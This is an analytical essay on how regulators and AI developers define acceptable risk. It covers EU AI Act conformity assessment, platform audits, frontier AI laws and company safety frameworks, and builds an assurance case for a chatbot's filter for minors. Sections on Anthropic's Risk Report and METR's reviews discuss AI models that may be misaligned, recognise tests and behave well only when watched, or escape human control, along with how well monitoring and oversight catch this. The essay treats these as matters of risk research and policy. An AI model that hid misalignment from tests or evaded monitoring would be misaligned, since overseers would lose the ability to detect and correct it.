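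Few providers could have met the draft as written. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 6% of the labels were wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image software. In medicine it can be unclear what counts as an error. The three experts in the IDx-DR trial settled disagreements by majority vote, so the outvoted expert could have been right.

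The Commission may not have meant the draft literally. Its explanatory recital said data should be "sufficiently" relevant, representative and free of errors, but a provider could not have relied on a recital to excuse a clear breach of the article. The final wording includes this leeway in the duty itself.

"To the best extent possible" is still demanding. It doesn't mention cost, unlike "reasonably practicable" in British safety law, and a provider could nearly always pay another team to check its labels again. Courts will probably read some proportionality into the phrase, because the duty would otherwise be endless, but no court has done so yet.

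### Who assesses a high-risk system

Before a provider can sell a high-risk system in the EU, it must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the legal requirements. In some cases the assessment must involve a notified body, an independent organisation (often a private company) that a national authority has approved for the task.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, education and most other uses listed in the Act | The provider |
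| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider may do it if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

A provider that assesses itself checks its quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the system and registers it in an EU database.

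A provider whose hiring tool wrongly rejects 8% of suitable applicants could decide that up to 10% is acceptable, record its reasons and sign the declaration. A competitor with the same error rate could set the limit at 5% and keep its tool off the market. Neither would obviously have broken the law. A national authority can disagree later, and for a large company the maximum fine for breaching these requirements is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

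The Act also handles updates much as the FDA's plans do. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The FDA approves such plans itself, whereas in the EU the provider often approves its own.

### Standards that don't exist yet

Harmonised standards are supposed to make these broad terms concrete. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write them and publishes references to the standards in the EU's Official Journal. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but if a provider follows one, the authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. They can rebut that presumption with evidence.

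In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies for a set of standards covering risk management, data, accuracy and other matters by April 2025. They missed that date. The first draft, on quality management, did not go out for public comment until October 2025, and a draft gives no presumption of conformity.

Partly because of this delay, legislators postponed the requirements through the Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment that also introduced the nudification ban. The requirements will now apply to the uses listed in the Act from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

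The lack of a standard can affect which duties a company has. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) considers software that detects people near a dangerous machine. Under EU law before the amendment, such software could need a notified body if no harmonised standard covered it, and that requirement would make it high-risk under the AI Act. With a suitable standard, the same software might have fallen outside the high-risk rules.

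Standards also move a political decision to a technical committee. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that much of the rule-making under the draft Act would happen in standards bodies, where industry has more people and money than consumer groups. A committee can properly decide how to measure a hiring tool's error rate, but it has no special authority to decide how many suitable applicants the tool may reject. If the standard leaves that limit to the provider, the presumption of conformity will cover the provider's method, but the provider will still have to defend the limit it chose.

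### Does compliance become paperwork?

Critics fear that companies will produce the right documents without making their products safer. Wolny and colleagues identify a gap in the law that supports this concern, finding "no structured argument" for why meeting the requirements of the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules would make a product safe. A company could have a risk process, documented data, logs and human oversight, and still sell software that fails to detect people in dim light.

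Under Article 82 of the EU AI Act, a national authority that finds a system dangerous can require the provider to fix it even if the system complies with the Act. This protects the public, but it also means a provider cannot treat correct documentation as proof of safety.

A medical device can differ greatly from what its manufacturer's documents describe. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone that it had no permission to use, until inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had audited PIP's quality management system for years and announced its visits in advance. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise inspections or examine devices, though it had to act on evidence of a problem. The EU's newer law on medical devices requires surprise audits at least once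 every five years.

*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) sets out three routes for machinery, in which a notified body examines a sample of the product, assesses the manufacturer's quality system, or checks each unit. PIP's implants show the weakness of relying on the quality system. For AI software, where every copy is the same, examining a sample should be more informative, but only if the examiners run the software on cases the developer didn't choose.

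Locherer and colleagues want AI developers to present a structured argument that the risk is tolerable, because they consider ticking off long lists of requirements insufficient. Adler and Klaes wrote in a 2022 article for KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standard-setting, that a detailed legal requirement may not belong in a valid safety argument for a particular product. They therefore want the law to concentrate on the main claims about safety.

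That approach makes inspection harder, because inspectors can check in an afternoon whether a system keeps logs but may disagree for months about whether it is acceptably safe. Few inspectors are able to judge acceptable safety, and Locherer and colleagues cite a warning that there may be too few notified bodies for AI safety components. Detailed requirements are worth keeping where they help inspectors investigate. Without logs, for example, nobody could find out why the software missed a worker.

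Paperwork is also more useful when it commits a company to something. Article 9 requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Setting these in advance made the IDx-DR trial convincing, but a provider that assesses itself need not show its thresholds to anyone before the test. A careless provider could set the threshold after the test, just below the result. Requiring providers to file their thresholds with an authority beforehand would take little effort and make the declaration more believable.

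### How sure an auditor has to be

The FDA uses "reasonable assurance" to mean that good evidence shows a device's benefits outweigh its risks. Auditors use the same phrase to describe how thoroughly they have checked a statement, whatever the statement is, so an auditor can have reasonable assurance that a company broke the law.

The international standard for audits of matters other than past financial results is ISAE 3000. It provides for two levels:

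- In a **reasonable assurance** engagement, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The auditor then gives a positive opinion, for instance that the company complied "in all material respects".
- In a **limited assurance** engagement, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The conclusion is negative in form: nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the company failed to comply.

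Neither level is a guarantee. ISAE 3000 treats reasonable assurance as less than absolute because auditors test samples, rely on judgement and usually have persuasive rather than conclusive evidence. The standard sets no percentage for either level.

An invented example shows how much the difference can matter. A platform must give users a reason when it removes their posts. One auditor interviews the staff and follows five removals through the system. Another checks 60 removals drawn at random. Neither finds a missing reason, so the first auditor can truthfully write that nothing came to their attention. By the calculation used earlier for failure-free tests, the 60 cases support an upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, while the five cases support a limit of about 45%.

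Even the second auditor's result leaves room for many failures. If the platform removes 100 million posts a year, a 5% failure rate would mean five million removals without a reason given to the user. The auditor has to decide whether that would be "material", and cannot determine this from the sample.

### Audits of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks their compliance with the Act's duties, including those on systemic risk. The Commission's detailed rules from 2024 require the audit to provide reasonable assurance, rather than only limited assurance.

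The auditor must give a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each duty. The auditor then combines these into an overall opinion, which is negative if any conclusion is negative. Suppose a platform has 50 duties and a 98% chance of complying with each, independently of the others. It has a 36% chance of complying with all of them, so a fairly careful company would usually get a negative opinion.

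Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Many of the overall opinions were negative, although the auditors found the same platforms compliant with most of the duties they checked. The overall opinion is a poor guide to how well a platform behaves, because a missing field in its public archive of advertisements can produce the same result as a failure to protect children. Readers learn much more from the conclusions on individual duties. A platform that gets a negative conclusion has a month to explain in writing how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations.

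Some duties are easy to audit. An auditor can check whether a platform has a complaints system by using it. The duty to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks is much harder to audit, because the Act doesn't define how effective a measure must be. Under the Commission's rules, the platform gives the auditor any benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can criticise those benchmarks, but without better ones may end up testing only whether the platform met its own standard.

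The Commission's rules provide for tests of algorithmic systems, and auditors can demand access to data and explanations. In the published reports, however, auditors relied heavily on methods from financial auditing, such as interviewing engineers, reading internal documents and checking samples of the company's controls. These methods can show that a manager approved each change to a recommendation system, or that the published explanation of the system matches the internal one, but not how many videos about self-harm the system recommends to a 14-year-old.

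An auditor could measure that directly by creating test accounts, giving them the viewing habits of teenagers and counting what the system recommends. The result would depend on how realistic the accounts were. The auditor would also need a limit on the number of such videos, set before the count, and neither the Act nor the Commission's rules provide one.

The auditor's independence is also a concern because the platform chooses and pays the firm. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result, restricts other work for the same client and requires platforms to change auditors after ten years. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned in 2022 of "audit washing", in which a weak audit makes a harmful system look respectable. The many negative opinions suggest that auditors have been willing to displease their clients, at least over duties with clear requirements. A positive opinion gives a platform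 limited protection because it doesn't bind the Commission, which can investigate the same conduct and reach the opposite conclusion.

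## What frontier AI rules mean by acceptable risk

The makers of the eye test could photograph 900 people's eyes and count the software's mistakes, but nobody can run a similar trial of whether an AI model would help someone build a biological weapon, and there have been no AI catastrophes to calculate a rate from. Governments have still begun to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of their rules let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, and some then hold the developer to its decision.

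### Europe: the developer sets the limit in advance

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning harms on a scale that could affect the whole EU. The Act doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives providers a method for setting one in its chapter on safety and security. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it. Meta refused, and providers that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way.

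A signatory works through these steps for each model:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model.
2. It tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or a description in words.
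3. It compares the result with criteria it has already written down. These are usually tiers of capability, such as how much of a cyberattack the model can carry out alone, and they must be measurable.
4. It allows a safety margin for whatever the assessment may have missed.
5. It decides whether each risk is acceptable. If one isn't, the provider has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess it again.

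The size of the margin can determine whether a model needs extra safeguards. Suppose a developer tests hacking ability with 100 tasks and has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 60. Its new model completes 40, but the developer thinks that better tools could add 15 after release and that its testers may have failed to bring out another 10. It should therefore treat the model as scoring 65 and add the safeguards before release. If it had allowed only for better tools, the total would be 55 and it could release the model without them. The Code lists the kinds of uncertainty that a margin has to cover but doesn't set its size.

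CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers choose how much risk to accept, but that setting the criteria in advance stops them from relaxing the limit when a launch is near. A provider can still rewrite its risk tiers between models, as long as it explains the change.

The Commission does not approve models before release. The provider sends it a report justifying the decision to proceed, and the Code normally also requires independent evaluators to test the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could therefore challenge a provider that set its tiers absurdly high, but it would have to explain what a reasonable tier is, which no court has yet considered.

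### California and New York: developers must keep their promises

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

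A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation.

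None of these duties sets a level of safety. A developer could apparently comply by publishing a framework that accepts a 10% chance of catastrophe and following it. A competitor that promised a limit of 1% and then released a model with a 5% risk would break the law, even though its model was safer.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that it is still legally unclear when a developer has violated its own framework. For example, a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" would be very hard to break.

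The law thus gives companies a reason to promise less, and some now keep a separate document for legal purposes. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover the Californian and European rules. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode has criticised Anthropic for doing much the same, complaining that its compliance framework has no binding provisions on the models it uses internally (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed flexibility.

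A company that failed to follow the more ambitious document could still face legal consequences. If it told the public that it followed a policy it had quietly dropped, the rule against misleading statements would probably apply.

New York came closer to setting a safety standard. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model if that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's SB 53. The enacted version requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. California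 had considered a similar "unreasonable risk" test in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

| Rule | Level of safety | Main ways to breach it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | "Acceptable", by criteria the developer sets and justifies | Proceeding with a model that fails the criteria |
| SB 53 | None | Having no framework, breaking it, misleading the public, hiding an incident |
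| RAISE, June 2025 text | No "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Deploying a model that creates such a risk |
| RAISE, as amended | None | Much the same as under SB 53 |

The ban in the earlier RAISE text would have worked much like a duty to take reasonable steps. The state's attorney general would have had to prove that a risk was unreasonable, perhaps before anyone had been hurt, and expert witnesses would have disagreed about how large it was. A developer could reasonably have complained that it could not know in advance which risks would count as unreasonable. But without the ban, neither state has an obvious way to act against a company that honestly publishes a reckless policy and follows it.

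### Federal tests without a published pass mark

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the US government can examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. Within weeks, however, the government had restricted models from two companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which returned on 1 July. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes the directive to national security concerns about the models' cyber capabilities. It also reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request so that officials could assess it, then released it publicly on 9 July.

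Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the administration's framework as licensing in practice. The government has not published what result a model needs to pass. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

There may be good reasons to keep some of the tests secret, since a detailed list of dangerous hacking tasks would help hackers. But the government could say what kinds of capability lead to a restriction, and what kinds of safeguard lift it, without publishing the tasks. At present a developer can't tell whether it is close to the limit, and the public can't tell what the government concluded when it let a model go ahead. The restrictions of June and July concerned what people might do with the models, so lifting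 them is weak evidence about the risk of loss of control.

### Danger shown and danger not ruled out

Developers' own policies mostly rely on capability thresholds. If a model can do some dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place. The policies differ in what a company does when its tests are inconclusive.

Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model raises a novice's chance of completing a hazardous laboratory procedure by 20 percentage points or more. In a small trial, the model raises it by 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 22. The company can release the model as it is if its rule requires safeguards only when tests show danger, but it has to add them if its rule requires safeguards unless tests rule out danger, because the true figure might be 20 or more. If a larger trial narrowed the interval to between 8 and 16, neither rule would require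 safeguards.

The burden of proof affects how thoroughly a company will test for danger. A company that has to act only on proof of danger benefits from a small, inconclusive trial. If it has to rule the danger out instead, inconclusive evidence counts against it, so it has a reason to run a larger trial.

In 2025 all three leading American developers took precautions before they had proof of the danger. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent because of biological risks. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each "critical capability level". Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and the company prepared a response although it judged that the model had not reached the critical level.

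OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. The framework specifies who decides, but the word "sufficiently" is too vague for outsiders to predict the decision.

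OpenAI announced that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did reach that level. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The early announcement gave outsiders a chance to ask about safeguards before the evidence was complete.

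People can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic's experience shows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined whether Anthropic's AI was speeding up AI research enough to be dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". If Anthropic had to act whenever it could not rule out a crossing, METR's doubt would arguably require it to act.

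The public can't easily settle that disagreement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is sensible on both safety and commercial grounds, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

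Companies can also weaken the consequences of crossing a threshold. Calvin objects that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends this change, too, as necessary flexibility. A company that stops alone may fall behind less careful competitors. But a commitment that lapses when competitors don't share it gives the public little protection in a race, when it would matter most.

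### OpenAI's turn to safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes beyond thresholds. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

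By 18 November, OpenAI had adopted safety cases as policy in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This should change the company's default. Under a threshold policy, a model can proceed unless a test finds a problem, whereas a safety case requires someone to argue that proceeding is safe.

Some of the supporting claims are specific enough to check. OpenAI says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and an outside engineer could time this. No comparable test exists for whether the company has "sufficiently minimized" a risk.

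### What the company policies commit to

Stelling and colleagues, all then at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The "best of peers" column in the table shows what a company would score if it adopted all the best practices found among the 12.

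| Area | What a good framework would contain | Median score | Best of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Known dangers, a search for unknown ones, and how each leads to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | A stated maximum risk and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Safeguards chosen in advance, with evidence that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Clear decision-makers, internal audit and outside scrutiny | 20% | 75% |
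| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

The companies scored lowest on the criteria closest to acceptable risk. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. They often reserved the right to decide later, with phrases such as "may consider". Several judged risk relative to their competitors' models, so each could relax its standards if the others did.

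The totals depend on the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues took their benchmark from an earlier paper led by their co-author Siméon Campos, and a company that disagreed with that benchmark would score badly however careful it was. They scored whether a commitment existed in writing, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so a careless company could outscore a careful one by having a more thorough document. Companies have since revised their frameworks.

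The gaps between columns are harder to dismiss than the totals, because if one company can appoint a risk officer or involve its internal auditors, the state of AI science can't be what stops the others. But the best-of-peers score for analysis was only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do that part well.

### A low estimate with little assurance

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed attempts by a developer to say how risky its models are. It covers misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its February report, though it thought the new evidence could still support the earlier rating.

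Anthropic reached the rating through numbered claims, each with a likelihood stated in words. One claim was that its models were "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned in all settings without the company's knowledge. Anthropic supported this with four narrower claims, based on earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the training of these particular models, and alignment tests. In each of the four, it judged such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

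Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. If the odds that a model is misaligned start out even, and each piece of evidence cuts them to a third of their previous value, four independent pieces reduce the probability to about 1%. If a single flaw undermines all four, they may be worth little more than one piece, which would leave the probability close to 25%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could be such a flaw.

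Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report from outside Anthropic in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

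A reviewer can consistently believe that a risk is low and that the evidence for this is poor. Suppose the reviewer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. If the developer's tests would catch 95% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If they would catch only 30%, the chance falls only to 7%. The reviewer's best guess is that the model is safe in both cases, though the weaker tests have barely changed the estimate. A court could settle a dispute about money on that best guess, but a 7% chance of being wrong is very large when the mistake could be catastrophic.

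METR agreed mainly because the model wasn't capable enough to do serious damage. The developer can't reuse that argument for a much more capable successor and would need to rely on alignment and monitoring, the parts of the case METR found less convincing.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

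Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Better access should help METR judge whether the monitoring works. It will help less in judging whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, since Anthropic's own staff have no reliable way to tell.

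### Should there be a number?

Some critics want developers to state the highest probability of catastrophe they will accept. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that states no figure still implies one through its choice of safeguards, but that outsiders cannot examine it. A published figure would also make it obvious when the company relaxed its standards.

HSE's guideline of 1 in 5,000 a year for industrial disasters covers about the scale of harm at which SB 53 begins. If a legislature applied the same limit to an AI model, the developer would need 15,000 years of use without a catastrophe to demonstrate compliance under the 3/n rule. Running ten similar models at once would reduce this to 1,500 years. The developer would therefore have to rely almost entirely on indirect evidence, as aircraft makers do, but without their long record of similar designs.

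Attempts to quantify the indirect evidence have so far produced very wide ranges. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues studied how often a weaker AI could successfully supervise a stronger one. For the same gap in ability, the success rate ranged from about 9% to 52% depending on the game used as the test. The researchers want developers to estimate the chance of losing control of advanced AI, but a developer could make that estimate look several times better by choosing a game with a higher success rate.

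Others would set a higher bar, which they accept nobody can meet yet. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, along with strong public support. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The ban would put the burden of proof on developers, who could not proceed while the science is unsettled. A leaked federal bill drafted by Anthropic would instead put the burden on the government. According to Calvin, the government would have to meet an enormously high bar to block a model.

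Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to verify companies' safety claims, let alone certify them against a limit. Cotra, who investigates such claims with METR, considers them too vague to prove or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on alignment tests only because training taught it to pass them. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that shared standards can follow.

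That seems right about the measurements, but a legislature can decide what risk the public should bear without precise ones. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a way to use a numerical risk limit without claiming to measure the risk exactly. A company or regulator would first state the tolerable probability of a given harm. Experts would use that limit to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without particular safeguards. Day-to-day decisions would then depend mainly on those capabilities, which developers can test.

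The experts' reasoning could still be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But if they published it, a critic could point to the faulty step, such as an assumption that only one user in a million would attempt an attack. At present, a critic who thinks a developer's "acceptable" risk is too high often can't tell whether the developer has underestimated the danger or is willing to accept more of it.

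## Building an AI assurance case to a stated standard

An assurance case explains, step by step, why a company believes its system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan trace the first formal ones to the British nuclear industry in 1965 (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). AI developers now write them about catastrophes that have never happened, but the method is easier to follow on a more ordinary problem.

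In June 2026 the UK government announced a ban on chatbots giving sexual content to under-18s. Children use chatbots more than adults do, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot with 200,000 British users under 18. Its software predicts each user's age and filters out sexual content for those who seem to be minors. Everyone else gets an adult version without this filter. The software mistakes 8% of the minors for adults (the reported figure for ChatGPT was 12%), so 16,000 of them have the adult version. All the figures for this company are invented.

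### The parts of a case

The company's case for its filter has five parts. The first three follow the definitions in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

- The **claim** is a statement that is either true or false. Here it is that the filter fails on at most 0.1% of risky prompts, meaning prompts likely to draw a sexual answer from an unfiltered chatbot.
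- The **evidence** is a record of 3,000 risky test prompts, none of which got a sexual answer.
- The **argument** connects the two. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 clean trials support an upper limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence.
- The **assumptions** are whatever else has to be true for the argument to work, such as that the test prompts resemble what teenagers write.
- The **known doubts**, which specialists call defeaters, are reasons to think that the claim may be false or unsupported.

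Barrett and colleagues sort doubts by which part of the argument they challenge. If the company's logs showed 50 failures in 10,000 real prompts, that would contradict the claim. If the filter's developers had graded the test answers, that would weaken the evidence. If every test was a single question, but teenagers drift into sexual role play over a long conversation, the evidence would be sound but would no longer support the claim.

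Assumptions are easy to leave out of an assurance case. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a developer claims that it could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The whole response takes seven days only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends, so the case must state and defend this assumption.

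### Wording the top claim

The top claim should answer the legal question, so the company first has to find out what that question is. The government has worded the chatbot ban in more than one way. The technology secretary wrote to Ofcom that the government would ban chatbots from "offering sexually explicit content to under-18s" (Kendall (2026), in *June progress statement*). Her department's fuller announcement, *Growing up in the online world* (DSIT, 2026), is about features. Anyone could use a general-purpose chatbot, but only people who had proved they were adults could use its sexually explicit features. Chatbots whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships would be closed to children altogether.

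The company's compliance can depend on which wording applies. If the filter fails and a 14-year-old gets an explicit paragraph, the company may have broken the ban under the letter's wording. It arguably has not under the department's wording, because the child never had access to the feature, although the Online Safety Act's existing duties on content harmful to children could still apply. The 16,000 minors with the adult version are the opposite case. They have the feature without having proved their age, so the company fails the department's test even if none of them ever asks for sexual content.

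In its July response, DSIT said later regulations would define which chatbots are covered and would exempt those typically used for business or customer service. The final wording could differ again, since DSIT's consultation page is now labelled as dating from the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". Until the regulations exist, the company can prepare a top claim for each of the likely tests.

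| Legal test | Top claim | Can the company support it? |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | "No under-18 ever gets sexual content from our chatbot" | No, and it knows the claim is false |
| Reasonable steps taken | "Given the risk, the cost and what we knew on 1 December, we took the steps that were reasonable" | Only if it can explain why it didn't require proof of age for the adult version |
| Rate below x with y confidence | "We are 95% confident that the filter fails on at most 0.1% of risky prompts like those we tested" | Yes for the filter, but not for the whole chatbot |
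| Residual risk acceptable | "The remaining exposure is below the limit set on 1 March, before we tested" | Only if somebody with the authority to do so set a limit |

These claims need different evidence. A low failure rate is only part of a reasonable-steps case, which also needs a record of the alternatives the company considered and why it rejected them. When the law sets a rate, the claim should state it. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues used, recommend this for any case meant to establish a probability.

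A claim of no failure is sometimes reasonable. The company could show that no account has the adult version without a recorded proof of age, because it can check every account, but it could never show that no child will see sexual content. The claim about accounts concerns a control rather than an outcome, and it is close to what the department's wording requires. Kendall herself wrote, mainly about the social media ban, that no ban can be "entirely watertight".

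### Which evidence to improve first

The 184,000 minors whom the software correctly identifies have the filter. If each sends five risky prompts a month, the filter receives 920,000, and a failure rate of up to 0.1% means up to 920 failures. The 16,000 minors with the adult version send another 80,000 risky prompts a month, and nothing blocks the answers. These account for almost 99% of the possible exposure. The company already has a test for the filter and could easily run more, but those tests would cover only the remaining 1% or so.

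The table compares three ways of improving the case. The last row assumes that the company applies the filter to everyone until they prove they are over 18, that 10% of minors try to get past that check, and that 1% of those who try succeed.

| Change | Risky prompts with no filter | Filter failures, upper limit | Total a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 | 920 | 80,920 |
| Ten times as many filter tests, all clean | 80,000 | 92 | 80,092 |
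| Age prediction misses 4% of minors instead of 8% | 40,000 | 960 | 40,960 |
| Filter for everyone until they prove their age | 1,000 | 999 | 1,999 |

More filter tests would reduce the total by about 1%, but only because the company could then rule out higher failure rates. The tests would not change how often the filter fails.

The company also needs evidence for the 8% figure. Suppose it tested the software on 500 teenagers of known age and the software classified 40 of them as adults. The 95% confidence interval would be 5.8% to 10.7%, so between about 11,500 and 21,500 minors could have the adult version. The difference between those two figures amounts to about 50,000 risky prompts a month. If the company keeps its present design, it should recruit more teenagers for this test before it writes another filter test. With 5,000 teenagers and the same error rate, the interval would narrow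 to 7.3% to 8.8%.

Requiring proof of age is much better than either, and it fits the department's wording. Only adults who want sexual content from the chatbot would have to show a document or take a selfie. The filter would then account for half the possible exposure, so the company's next step should be to test it further, which would now be worth the money.

### When failures share a cause

The total of 1,999 is too low because it is calculated as if the 200 minors who get past the age check send five risky prompts a month, like everyone else. They presumably went to the trouble of beating the check because they wanted sexual content, so they would also send more of these prompts. If they send 50 each, they add 10,000 prompts instead of 1,000, and the total rises to about 11,000.

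The filter figure has a similar weakness. If the 3,000 test prompts are rewordings of 100 templates, they may count as only 100 trials, and the filter could fail about 30,000 times a month.

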